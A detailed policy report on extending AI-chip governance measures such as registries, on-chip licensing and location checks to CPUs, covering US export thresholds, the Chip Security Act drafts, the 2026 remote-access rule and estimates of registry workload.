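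A broken chip stays on the register. The draft treaty counts faulty and surplus chips as working until the international body has certified their destruction, and it forbids salvaging parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it secretly.

A registry can fail if owners lie, countries refuse to take part, or a factory never records the chip. Sastry and colleagues worry least about unrecorded factories, because one that made chips near the state of the art would be very difficult to build.

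### The same life for a CPU

Modern processors can identify themselves cryptographically, and the Pentium III had a readable serial number as early as 1999. It would therefore be easy to create a CPU's first registry entry, but not the later ones.

A bank might sell its old servers to a refurbisher after five years. The refurbisher removes the CPUs from their sockets and sells them separately to repair shops, hobbyists and small hosting companies. A registry would need an entry for each of these sales. If the draft treaty's rules for AI chips applied to CPUs, a person selling a used server would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for an international body to approve the sale. The computer would work just as well if its owner ignored the rules.

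Mobile phones show that a register can work for a mass-market product. Every phone has an identification number, and IAPS describes how networks check it against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect any that match. Networks can enforce the list because a phone is of limited use without a connection, but a CPU can run without an operator's approval. The list also covers only phones known to be stolen, so it requires much less information than a record of every device's owner and location.

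Return requests would also be more disruptive for CPUs. A server may keep running after losing one of its accelerators, but a server with a single CPU can't run without it. Most laptop processors are soldered to the board, so the owner would have to hand over the whole computer and perhaps the files on it.

Many old computers sit in cupboards or pass through informal recyclers. If each processor counted as working until an official certified its destruction, the registry would gradually fill with CPUs that no longer existed. If officials instead accepted the owner's word, smugglers could falsely report that their CPUs had been destroyed.

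As Sastry and colleagues suggest for AI chips, a government could limit the registry to sales that raise few privacy concerns, such as bulk deliveries of server processors to data centres. Officials would know who first bought each delivery, but would lose track of the processors once the buyer resold them in small lots. A company could build a large cluster from many small second-hand purchases, none of which would appear in the registry.

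### How a licence runs out

O'Gara and colleagues divide an on-chip licensing system into the licence, a meter for how much work the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip.

The licence is a small digital file that sets how much work a chip may do. A regulator or other provider writes it and signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that the owner can't change. The file names the chip it is for, so the owner can't use it on another. It also carries a number that rises with each new licence, which lets the chip reject old ones.

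The meter keeps a count while the chip is working. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, because they are easy to track and roughly reflect how much arithmetic an AI chip has done. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second uses about 5.2 million billion cycles in 30 days. A licence for that many cycles would last a month in constant use, or longer if the chip were sometimes idle.

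The RAND design would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal speed once its allowance ran out, so a one-month training run would take more than eight years. To return to full speed, the owner would need a new licence. The chip can check the licence's signature by itself, so it doesn't need a permanent internet connection, and an owner could deliver the licence file to an isolated data centre by hand.

Rajaraman and colleagues combine licensing with their location check. Each time a chip passes the check, it gets a short lease to compute. If the lease expires, the chip pauses until it passes again. An earlier design permanently erased the key of a chip that failed. They rejected this because their time limit is strict enough to fail about one honest reply in a thousand. A chip tested every hour would fail around nine times a year, and under the earlier design the first failure would disable it permanently.

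The leases limit the harm from a compliant chip's occasional failure, but the system still flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 tests. If failures are independent, a compliant chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that many in any given 1,000 tests.

Licensing is less developed than location verification. Ansari cites a design with 10,000 small licence-checking blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That makes fewer than 400 million in total, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so space is unlikely to be the obstacle. Time is a bigger problem. Ansari also cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

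An owner might try to tamper with the meter or bypass the mechanism that slows the chip. Whoever issues the licences could also disable computers in other countries, which Ansari thinks many governments would find unacceptable. Foster nevertheless plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

### Stopping a CPU stops the machine

When an accelerator's licence expires, the CPU beside it keeps running, so the operating system still works, users can save their files, and the server can request a new licence. If the CPU stops, all of this stops, including the program that requests licences. Any accelerators that depend on that CPU for data will soon be idle.

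Slowing the CPU to 1% of its normal speed would be little better. A database that answers in a tenth of a second would take ten seconds, and many programs would time out. If the machine ran a hospital's records or a factory's safety system, a late licence or an error at the licensing office could cause serious harm. The designers could reduce this risk by adding a separate small processor to fetch new licences, or by warning owners well in advance, though that would also help people who intended to break the rules.

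PCs already have a feature, Secure Boot, that can stop the whole machine. It checks the signature on the startup software and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of the throttling that licences would use. But Secure Boot normally acts only at startup and is meant to keep out unauthorised software, whereas a licensing system would have to interrupt a machine whose software was working properly.

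Clock cycles are also a poor measure of AI work on a CPU. An accelerator in an AI data centre spends most of its cycles on AI, but a CPU uses the same kind of cycles to send email or sort a list. A bank that trains no AI models would still use up its monthly allowance of cycles on ordinary work.

A more suitable meter would count only the operations in the CPU's matrix engine, and an expired licence would disable only that engine, so the machine could still run everything else. This is probably the most practical form of licensing for CPUs, but programs could still do the same multiplications more slowly on the CPU's ordinary vector units. Disabling those as well would affect video, scientific software and many other programs unrelated to AI.

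Intel has already sold licences for individual parts of a CPU through On Demand, the product to which the RAND researchers compared their design. The programme was introduced with Intel's 2023 Xeon server processors and let customers pay to activate features already in the silicon, such as circuits for encryption and compression, but not the matrix engine.

On Demand shows that a chipmaker can activate part of a CPU after selling it. It is weaker evidence on whether licences would hold up against a hostile owner. A customer who didn't pay still had a working server without some extras, and a cheat could cost Intel at most the price of the feature. A military rival would have far more money and a much stronger motive to break the licence than such a customer. A government trying to stop that rival would also want licences that expire, so it could withdraw permission later.

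CPU monitoring also has a commercial precedent. Since a 2016 agreement with Intel, the Chinese company Montage Technology and Tsinghua University have adapted Intel's Xeons for Chinese customers under the name Jintide. Tom's Hardware reports that the Jintide C6P series uses the same silicon as Intel's Xeon 6 processors and adds encryption algorithms and "surveillance features". The likely buyers are in government, healthcare and finance.

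In a design the partners presented in 2019, a reconfigurable processor in the same package as the Xeon cores monitored them as they ran, to catch suspicious behaviour by the hardware. This helps a buyer who doesn't fully trust a foreign chip. A regulator could perhaps use a similar arrangement to watch for AI work, but the regulator would then be monitoring the owner, who would have a strong reason to buy a CPU without it.

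## Which processors the US rules and bills cover

US export controls already apply to some CPUs, probably by accident. The controls cover any processor that passes certain performance thresholds, and a few server CPUs have passed them. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips end up, originally used the same categories and would have covered the same CPUs. A version drafted in June 2026 explicitly excludes CPUs. An exporter may need US permission to send a fast server CPU to China, but if Congress passes that version, the Act would not require anyone to check where the CPU went afterwards.

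### The thresholds for advanced chips

The United States sorts the products it controls into numbered categories called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Advanced computing chips belong to 3A090, and computers that contain them belong to 4A090. BIS lists the kinds of chip 3A090 is meant to cover, such as GPUs and tensor processing units. CPUs are not on the list, but CSET points out that the rule does not exempt them, so a CPU that meets the criteria needs a licence like any other chip.

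The criteria are the chip's TPP, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds in its October 2023 rule:

| TPP | Performance density | Sending a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice |
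| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice |

Chips in the first two rows fall under paragraph 3A090.a and those in the last two under 3A090.b. "Advance notice" refers to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC. The exporter tells BIS about a planned sale, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead. CSET describes the exception as an expedited licence.

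3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. It covers any chip at 4,800 or above, whatever its market, though a seller of non-data-centre chips can use the NAC route. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was slightly over that threshold, so NVIDIA made a slower version for China, the 4090D.

For CPUs, the marketing test mostly separates servers from personal computers. Intel sells its Xeon line for data centres, so a Xeon is covered once it reaches one of the lower thresholds, while a laptop processor would have to reach 4,800. The test concerns how the maker designed and sold the chip, so filling a warehouse with desktop processors does not change their classification.

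### The lower control that names CPUs

A second category, 3A991.p, does mention CPUs. It covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, or that can exchange at least 150 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory. These thresholds are low, and the hypothetical 50-core CPU from earlier would pass the first even without a matrix engine, at 15 trillion operations per second.

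The export restrictions on these chips are also much milder. BIS controls them for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence to ship them to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but generally not to an ordinary civilian buyer in China.

BIS revised the two categories at the same time and named CPUs in only one of them. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend 3A090 to cover CPUs or did not expect a CPU to reach its thresholds for some years. This is a reasonable guess about officials' thinking, but an exporter whose CPU met the written criteria could not rely on it.

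### Is a 64-core Xeon covered?

The Xeon Platinum 8592+, which Intel released in December 2023, shows how close an ordinary server CPU can come. It has 64 cores, each with an AMX matrix engine that can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. With all its cores busy, the chip can run at up to 2.9 billion cycles per second (2.9 GHz). Its theoretical maximum is therefore:

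64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion = about 380 trillion operations per second

380 × 8 bits = a TPP of about 3,040

With 16-bit numbers the engine does half as many operations, so the TPP is the same. An H100 scores about 5.2 times as much.

The processor consists of two pieces of silicon with a combined area of about 1,526 square millimetres, according to outside estimates. Dividing its TPP of 3,040 by that area gives a performance density of about 2.0, roughly a tenth of the H100's. The third row of the table covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, so an exporter would have to notify BIS before sending this chip to China.

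However, the result depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. Intel lists a base speed of 1.9 GHz for the 8592+, which the chip should sustain under heavy work, and a top speed of 3.9 GHz, which it reaches only when few cores are busy.

| Clock speed used | TPP | Performance density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz (base) | 1,990 | 1.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| 2.9 GHz (all cores boosted) | 3,040 | 2.0 | Advance notice |
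| 3.9 GHz (highest boost) | 4,090 | 2.7 | Advance notice |

The dividing line is at about 2.3 GHz. CSET used the all-core boost speed where it could find one and the base speed otherwise. It notes that BIS has not told companies which speed to use, and recommends that BIS publish a standard method for CPUs. However, under the existing rule the calculation should use the maximum performance theoretically possible, which favours one of the boosted speeds, so an exporter who relied on the base speed would be taking a legal risk.

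Almost all of the chip's TPP comes from its matrix engines (AMX). The vector units in the same cores perform at most 256 eight-bit operations per cycle, an eighth as many as the matrix engines, so without AMX the TPP would be about 380. CSET expects that Intel and AMD could easily make compliant versions for China by disabling such features.

### The CPUs that CSET found

CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products to see which the controls covered. It identified Tesla's D1 chip and three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs as possibly needing a full licence for China. Thirteen Intel Xeons appeared eligible for the NAC route, the same status the 8592+ has at 2.9 GHz.

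The four chips in the stricter group are not representative of the ordinary CPU market. Tachyum, a start-up, has repeatedly postponed the Prodigy. Tesla designed the D1 for its own AI-training supercomputer, and many people would call it an accelerator rather than a CPU. It performs 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 5,800. The 13 Xeons matter more because they come from Intel, one of the two companies that dominate server CPUs.

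These results do not show what proportion of CPUs the rules cover. The 900 products were mostly other kinds of AI hardware, and included designs and circuit boards as well as finished chips. CSET prioritized checking products with a TPP of at least 1,600. It could not find the die area of some chips, so it could not calculate their performance density. It also warns companies not to use its table to decide whether they are complying with the law.

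The study also seems to date from 2024, since it uses Intel's 2023 revenue and describes most of the CPUs that passed the thresholds as reaching volume production only that year. CSET expected more CPUs to pass the thresholds as manufacturing improved and customers wanted more AI performance. At the per-core performance of the 8592+, a chip would need 102 cores to reach a TPP of 4,800. Intel has sold Xeons with 128 AMX-equipped cores since 2024, so mainstream CPUs can now reach the range that requires a full licence.

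The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still grant a licence when one is required. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The D1 and the 8592+ are both far below the TPP limit of 21,000 for this treatment, but there are other conditions too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have decided whether it wants to control CPUs. Its latest major rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule's summary and background discuss advanced semiconductors in general and do not mention CPUs. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, and none is an exemption for CPUs.

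The uncertainty now affects sales to more countries. The November rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered customers. If a server CPU belongs in 3A090, its exporter could need a licence to sell it to a bank in Singapore as well as one in Shanghai.

### The Chip Security Act as first written

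The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, originally covered chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, products in two related categories whose codes end in ".z", and products in any successor categories. BIS uses the ".z" ending for products that belong mainly to another category but also meet the criteria for advanced computing.

The bill did not exempt CPUs. Any CPU that BIS treated as a 3A090 chip could not have left the United States without a way to verify its location. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have had 180 days after the bill became law to impose this requirement.

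A second stage would have required Commerce to study additional mechanisms within a year, including checks on what a chip was computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce would then have had two years to require any that it considered appropriate. This might have led to something like on-chip licensing for accelerators and, for CPUs, a government-required function that could stop the whole machine.

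Later versions were more cautious. That August, a text offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) doubled the time for introducing location verification to about a year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, said it had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman attributes the longer deadlines to pressure from the semiconductor industry, but presents this as an assumption.

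### How the June 2026 version leaves out CPUs

In June 2026 Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from the original in several ways that matter for CPUs:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | 3A090, 4A090 and related categories | Much the same, but only products for data centres |
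| CPUs | No exemption | Excluded by name |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters must provide | Location verification | One of several kinds of check |
| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional, with more companies obliged to supply information |
| Disabling chips | A subject for study | The Act does not direct Commerce to require it |

The new definition leaves out microprocessors, "such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs or similar products. It also leaves out chips that manage network traffic. Brian Mast, who chairs the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee, filed a separate chip-export amendment that excludes CPUs in the same words, so the exclusion is unlikely to be one drafter's mistake. Excluding CPUs also suggests that the drafters thought the existing categories might cover them.

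The bill does not define what makes a processor "similar" to a GPU, which leaves some doubt about newer chips. A Xeon with matrix engines is still a CPU in the ordinary sense, and its maker would have a strong case for exclusion. AMD's MI300A is harder to classify because it combines CPU and GPU cores in one package. A smaller drafting problem is that the exclusion defines a "covered integrated circuit", while the bill's main duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". A court would probably read the two terms together, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

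Even without the exclusion, a CPU maker might still avoid the security requirement. The amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require security mechanisms for chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". The test in 3A090, by contrast, concerns data centres of any kind, including those that run websites and databases. A company could argue that it designed its server CPU for that work and not for AI, though the argument would be weaker if its advertisements promoted the chip's AI performance.

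### What the bill would require for other chips

The June text accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and some need no special function in the chip:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
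- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce could vary the mechanisms it requires by region or company, depending on the risk of smuggling. A trusted American cloud company might only have to confirm that it still controls its chips, while a reseller in a high-risk country might need location checks. Rehman criticises the word "periodic" because inspections on a predictable schedule would let a smuggler move equipment before the inspectors arrived.

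This flexibility weakens one possible reason for excluding CPUs. Locating millions of laptops by timing their replies would be difficult, but an inspector who was already counting accelerators in a large data centre once a year could count the server CPUs too without much difficulty. The bill could have covered bulk shipments of the fastest server CPUs without requiring any new technology.

The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, but would not require it to. This record could become a form of chip registry. The 2025 version let Commerce demand the necessary information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June version extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically protecting an exported chip, which should make it easier to follow chips from one reseller to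 the next. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty.

Other clauses limit what the law would require. The Act would not direct Commerce to:

- require a mechanism that could reduce a chip's capability, such as a kill switch, or geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places;
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware;
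- impose duties on a factory that makes chips but does not design them;
- apply the requirements to chips inside the United States.

These clauses prevent anyone from reading the Act as an order to install kill switches, but they don't ban the switches, and a further clause preserves whatever enforcement powers Commerce has under other laws. On-chip licensing would probably need separate legislation. The rule on hardware changes also favours simple location checks over designs such as a 5G radio in the chip's package, because companies can add the checks to existing chips through software or firmware.

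Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and one year to finalise them. It would have to study possible improvements within two years, and then each year for three more years, but it would no longer have to require the ones it found appropriate. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and harmed national security, and if certain other conditions were met. For example, Commerce would have to find that its other export powers had not dealt with the problems caused by competing foreign chips that the law does not cover.

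### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, though it was close. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that it was one of three export-control bills due to be added to the Senate's version of the defence bill. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the Match Act. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

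Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that Congress might release the combined text within days.

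That text will determine whether CPUs remain excluded. If Congress kept the June definition, the law would not apply to them. If it returned to the original definition, which relied on the export categories alone, whether a 64-core Xeon needed tracking could depend on the choice of clock speed.

### The November 2026 limit on remote access

A company can also use a chip without buying it, by renting time on a computer in another country. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using overseas data centres to get round the controls on buying chips. BIS calls this hardware "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence".

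Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that already own the chips and start serving such a company. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

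An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each. It would take about 3,950 of the Xeons described above to reach it. Operators can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips between sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share work and data as a single system. Two linked sites that each provided 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would together exceed the limit.

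12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running constantly at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. It would reach the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10²³, in about a day and a half. The limit therefore covers clusters much smaller than those that train the largest models.

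But the total includes only items in 3A090, apart from high-bandwidth memory, and those in 4A090 and the related ".z" categories. If the Xeon's exporter correctly places it in 3A090, 3,950 of them reach the limit, but if it belongs outside 3A090, a data centre could rent 10,000 of them to a Chinese company and none would count.

The same applies to a mixed data centre, where an operator could provide 700 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, and add any number of CPUs that fall outside the advanced-computing categories. The CPUs would give the customer computing power that doesn't count towards the limit, though they might not add much useful AI performance. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

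## How many CPUs are sold and what tracking them would involve

A rule that covered every CPU would apply to more than a hundred times as many chips as a rule for accelerators alone. Companies shipped about 10 million AI accelerators in 2025, compared with more than 1.5 billion PCs and smartphones. Server CPUs with matrix engines probably numbered fewer than 20 million, so tracking them would be roughly as large a task as tracking accelerators.

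### Accelerator sales

Most chipmakers do not publish how many accelerators they sell, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers. The most complete attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database covering the largest makers. Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's AI hardware revenue by an estimated average price. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and for Huawei it relies on analysts' estimates.

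Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 8.5 million accelerators sold in 2024 and 7.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Its figures for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete, since they stop in October for NVIDIA and leave out AMD. If sales in that quarter matched the third quarter's, the total for 2025 was about 10.4 million. Epoch's data cover about 20.7 million chips sold since the start of 2022, most of which are probably still in use.

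Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They can be partly checked against figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The database also leaves out gaming graphics cards, which some people use for AI. These errors matter little when comparing accelerators with CPUs, because even 15 million accelerators would be about 1% of the number of PCs and phones.

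No full count exists for 2026 yet. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about the same number as a year earlier, but with around 2.5 times the total computing power. A registry has to record each chip once, however fast it is, so its workload may grow much more slowly than the world's AI computing power. TPUs are only one family of chips, though, and NVIDIA's sales may have followed a different pattern.

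### CPU sales

Market researchers mostly publish counts of finished machines. Nearly all phones and PCs have one main processor, so these counts are a good guide to the number of processors in them. The counts leave out processors that shops sell separately to people who build or repair their own computers.

The market research firm IDC, which collects data in over 90 countries, counted 284.7 million PCs shipped in 2025 (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026, *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*). Its count covers desktops, laptops and workstations. Gartner (2026), a competing firm, counted more than 270 million. IDC's preliminary total for smartphones is 1.26 billion, excluding refurbished phones (IDC, 2026).

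PC sales have since fallen because memory chips are scarce. IDC forecast a drop of 11.3% for 2026, to about 253 million. Sales fell 20.1% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). IDC also expected smartphone sales to decline in 2026.

Server shipments, by contrast, are growing. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, reports that 15.6 million servers shipped in 2025 and expects growth of 19.2% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 18.6 million, because AI agents rely heavily on CPUs. When an agent searches files or runs a program, that work happens on a CPU, even if the language model runs on an accelerator.

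Estimates of server sales differ more than estimates of PC sales. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Market Share*, counted 2.94 million servers for Gartner in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate, the annual total would be fewer than 12 million, about a quarter below the DIGITIMES figure.

The number of server CPUs is even less certain, because most servers have either one or two. The 15.6 million servers of 2025 therefore contained between 16 and 31 million CPUs. If we assume an average of 1.5 per server, the total is about 23 million.

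| | Shipped in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | About 10 million | No full-year figure |
| Server CPUs | About 23 million | About 28 million |
| PCs | 285 million | About 253 million |
| Smartphones | 1,260 million | A decline |

The table omits tablets (IDC expected about 139 million in 2026) and the small processors inside cars, televisions, factory machines and household appliances. These embedded processors outnumber all the others, but most are far too slow to matter for AI.

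### How many have a matrix engine?

No market researcher seems to publish the share of CPUs with matrix engines, but sales by company give a rough idea. Intel's AMX was the important matrix engine in servers in 2025, and AMD's server processors did not yet have one. Wccftech's *Global Client CPU Shipments Were Up 2.7% In Q4 2025* reports that Intel had 71% of the server CPU market in the last quarter of 2025 and AMD had 28.8%.

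Intel's share is an upper limit on the share of server CPUs with AMX, because Intel also sells server processors without it, including older models and a line with many small, efficient cores. The two shares add up to almost 100%, so they seem to leave out server chips based on Arm designs. Taking 71% of 23 million gives at most about 17 million server CPUs with matrix engines.

Most PCs don't have a matrix engine because Intel and AMD have left them out of their ordinary PC processors, although many newer models have a neural processing unit, a separate AI circuit on the same chip. Apple is the main exception. It has put matrix hardware in its phone and computer processors for years and now supports Arm's SME instructions. According to IDC, Apple shipped 25.6 million computers and 247.8 million phones in 2025.

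Apple's devices and Intel's servers together account for about 290 million processors, or a little under a fifth of all the CPUs in the table. Including some expensive Android phones would raise the share slightly. About 85% of the 290 million are in iPhones, so a law that applied to "CPUs with matrix engines" would mostly regulate phones. A government that wanted to track CPUs useful for large AI projects would also have to limit the law to servers, perhaps with the marketing test that BIS already uses.

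### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator could learn a lot about where accelerators are by asking those companies.

Servers are more spread out, but 57% of those shipped in 2025 still went to cloud data centres, according to DIGITIMES. The other 43%, about 6.7 million machines, went to banks, hospitals, universities, government offices and other buyers, who order anywhere from one server to thousands at a time.

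PCs and phones are at the other extreme. The five largest PC brands sold about three-quarters of all PCs in 2025, but smaller companies sold the other 69 million. Smartphone brands outside the top five sold 400 million phones. Each brand sells through its own network of distributors, shops and phone companies, and most final owners are individuals.

Intel and AMD still make most server and PC processors, so a registry could get most of its first entries from two companies. This is becoming less true as Amazon, Google and Microsoft design Arm-based CPUs for their own data centres and NVIDIA sells its own Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's most popular Blackwell systems contain one Grace CPU for every two GPUs, so it could have sold more than a million Grace CPUs by October 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell sales.

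Many more companies make phone and embedded processors. Arm licenses its designs to firms around the world, which have the chips made by a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. A company can also use RISC-V, an open instruction set that requires no licence. A government could ask Arm to make registration a condition of its licences, but nobody can impose that condition on everyone who uses RISC-V.

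Server manufacturers matter too, because they know which customer received which processor. DIGITIMES notes that Chinese manufacturers are winning a growing share of orders from Chinese cloud companies. If a registry relied on manufacturers to report their sales, its records would be least reliable in China, the country US officials care about most.

A server usually has more than one owner during its life. Large cloud companies have recently planned to use a server for about five or six years, after which they may reuse it, scrap it or sell it to a dealer. Millions of servers reach this age every year. If only a tenth of the CPUs sold in 2025 eventually went to a second owner, there would still be 2.3 million resales to record, many of them to buyers in other countries.

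### Chips that are already in use

If servers and PCs last five years and sell at 2025 rates, about 115 million server CPUs and 1.4 billion PCs would be in use. These figures are rough, since sales vary from year to year and many owners keep their computers longer.

Most of the proposed mechanisms could not be added to CPUs that have already been sold, because a manufacturer can't put a new secret key, a tamper-resistant meter or a circuit that enforces a licence into a finished chip.

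Software could do part of the job. Intel and AMD can change some of a processor's behaviour with microcode, a layer of low-level instructions inside the chip. Intel has used microcode updates to switch off TSX, a feature for parallel programs that turned out to have security flaws. In principle, a similar update might restrict a matrix engine or help with a location check.

But a microcode update disappears when the computer is turned off, and the startup software or the operating system has to load it again each time. An owner who doesn't want the update can keep using the old software. This is acceptable for a security fix, which most owners want, but a smuggler would refuse a tracking update. Motherboard makers have also stopped issuing updates for many older machines.

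A registry requires no change to the chip, but the government would have to know where each chip is. Manufacturers know who bought a processor from them, but usually not who has it five years later. The government would have to ask owners to register their old CPUs voluntarily, and owners with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

The practical choice would be to start with new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out. The registry would miss older server CPUs, but this matters less for AI because most of them have no matrix engine. AMX, Intel's matrix engine, first appeared in its server processors in January 2023.

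### The registry's workload

Suppose a registry covered only chips sold in 2025 and received one report for each change of owner. If each chip changed hands three times between the factory and its first user, accelerators would produce about 30 million reports and PCs about 855 million. A modern database could easily store either number, but getting people to send the reports would be difficult. If sellers forgot or falsified one in a hundred, 300,000 reports would be missing or false for accelerators and 8.6 million for PCs.

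False alarms are a similar problem. If the regulator also checks each chip's location, and one in a thousand correctly reported chips fails the check, someone has to investigate each failure.

BIS would often have to resolve alarms about exported chips. In recent years it has had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, with some help from visiting agents and embassy staff, and these officers also handle many other products. If 12 officers did nothing else and each resolved one alarm every working day, they would resolve about 3,000 a year.

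| Chips sold in 2025 | Number | False alarms per round of checks | Time for 12 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 10 million | 10,000 | 3 years |
| Server CPUs with matrix engines | At most 17 million | 17,000 | 6 years |
| All server CPUs | 23 million | 23,000 | 8 years |
| PCs | 285 million | 285,000 | 95 years |
| Servers, PCs and smartphones | 1,570 million | 1.57 million | 520 years |

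The officers could not keep up even with accelerators, especially if the checks were monthly. Limiting a registry of all CPUs to server CPUs with matrix engines would remove about 99% of its false alarms. The remaining false alarms would be at most 1.7 times as many as those for accelerators, so adding these CPUs to an accelerator registry might nearly triple its work but would not change the kind of work.

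The table overstates the work, partly because it includes chips that never leave the United States, which an export rule would not need to check. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. If the same share of chips is there, only about 2.8 million of the 10 million accelerators are abroad, and a round of checks would produce 2,800 false alarms. CPU sales are probably less concentrated in the United States, so exempting domestic chips would reduce the work less for CPUs.

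A regulator could also repeat a failed check before sending an officer. If failures are independent, only one honest chip in a million fails twice in a row. That leaves 10 false alarms for accelerators, 17 for server CPUs with matrix engines and 285 for PCs. Twelve officers could handle all of these.

However, repeating the check does not help when a chip fails for a lasting reason, such as having no internet connection. If 1% of PCs had such a problem, 2.85 million would fail every time. Accelerators are usually online and in one place, as are most servers. The risk of lasting failures is a stronger reason for leaving out PCs than their number alone.

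### How many alarms would be real?

Officers also need to know how likely an alarm is to point to a smuggled chip. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which is about 2.6% of the roughly 17.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's data for those years. If every smuggled chip failed its check, along with one in a thousand of the chips that weren't smuggled, there would be 450,000 real alarms and 17,000 false ones, so about 96% of alarms would be real. The smuggling estimate is uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, nearly three-quarters of alarms would still be real.

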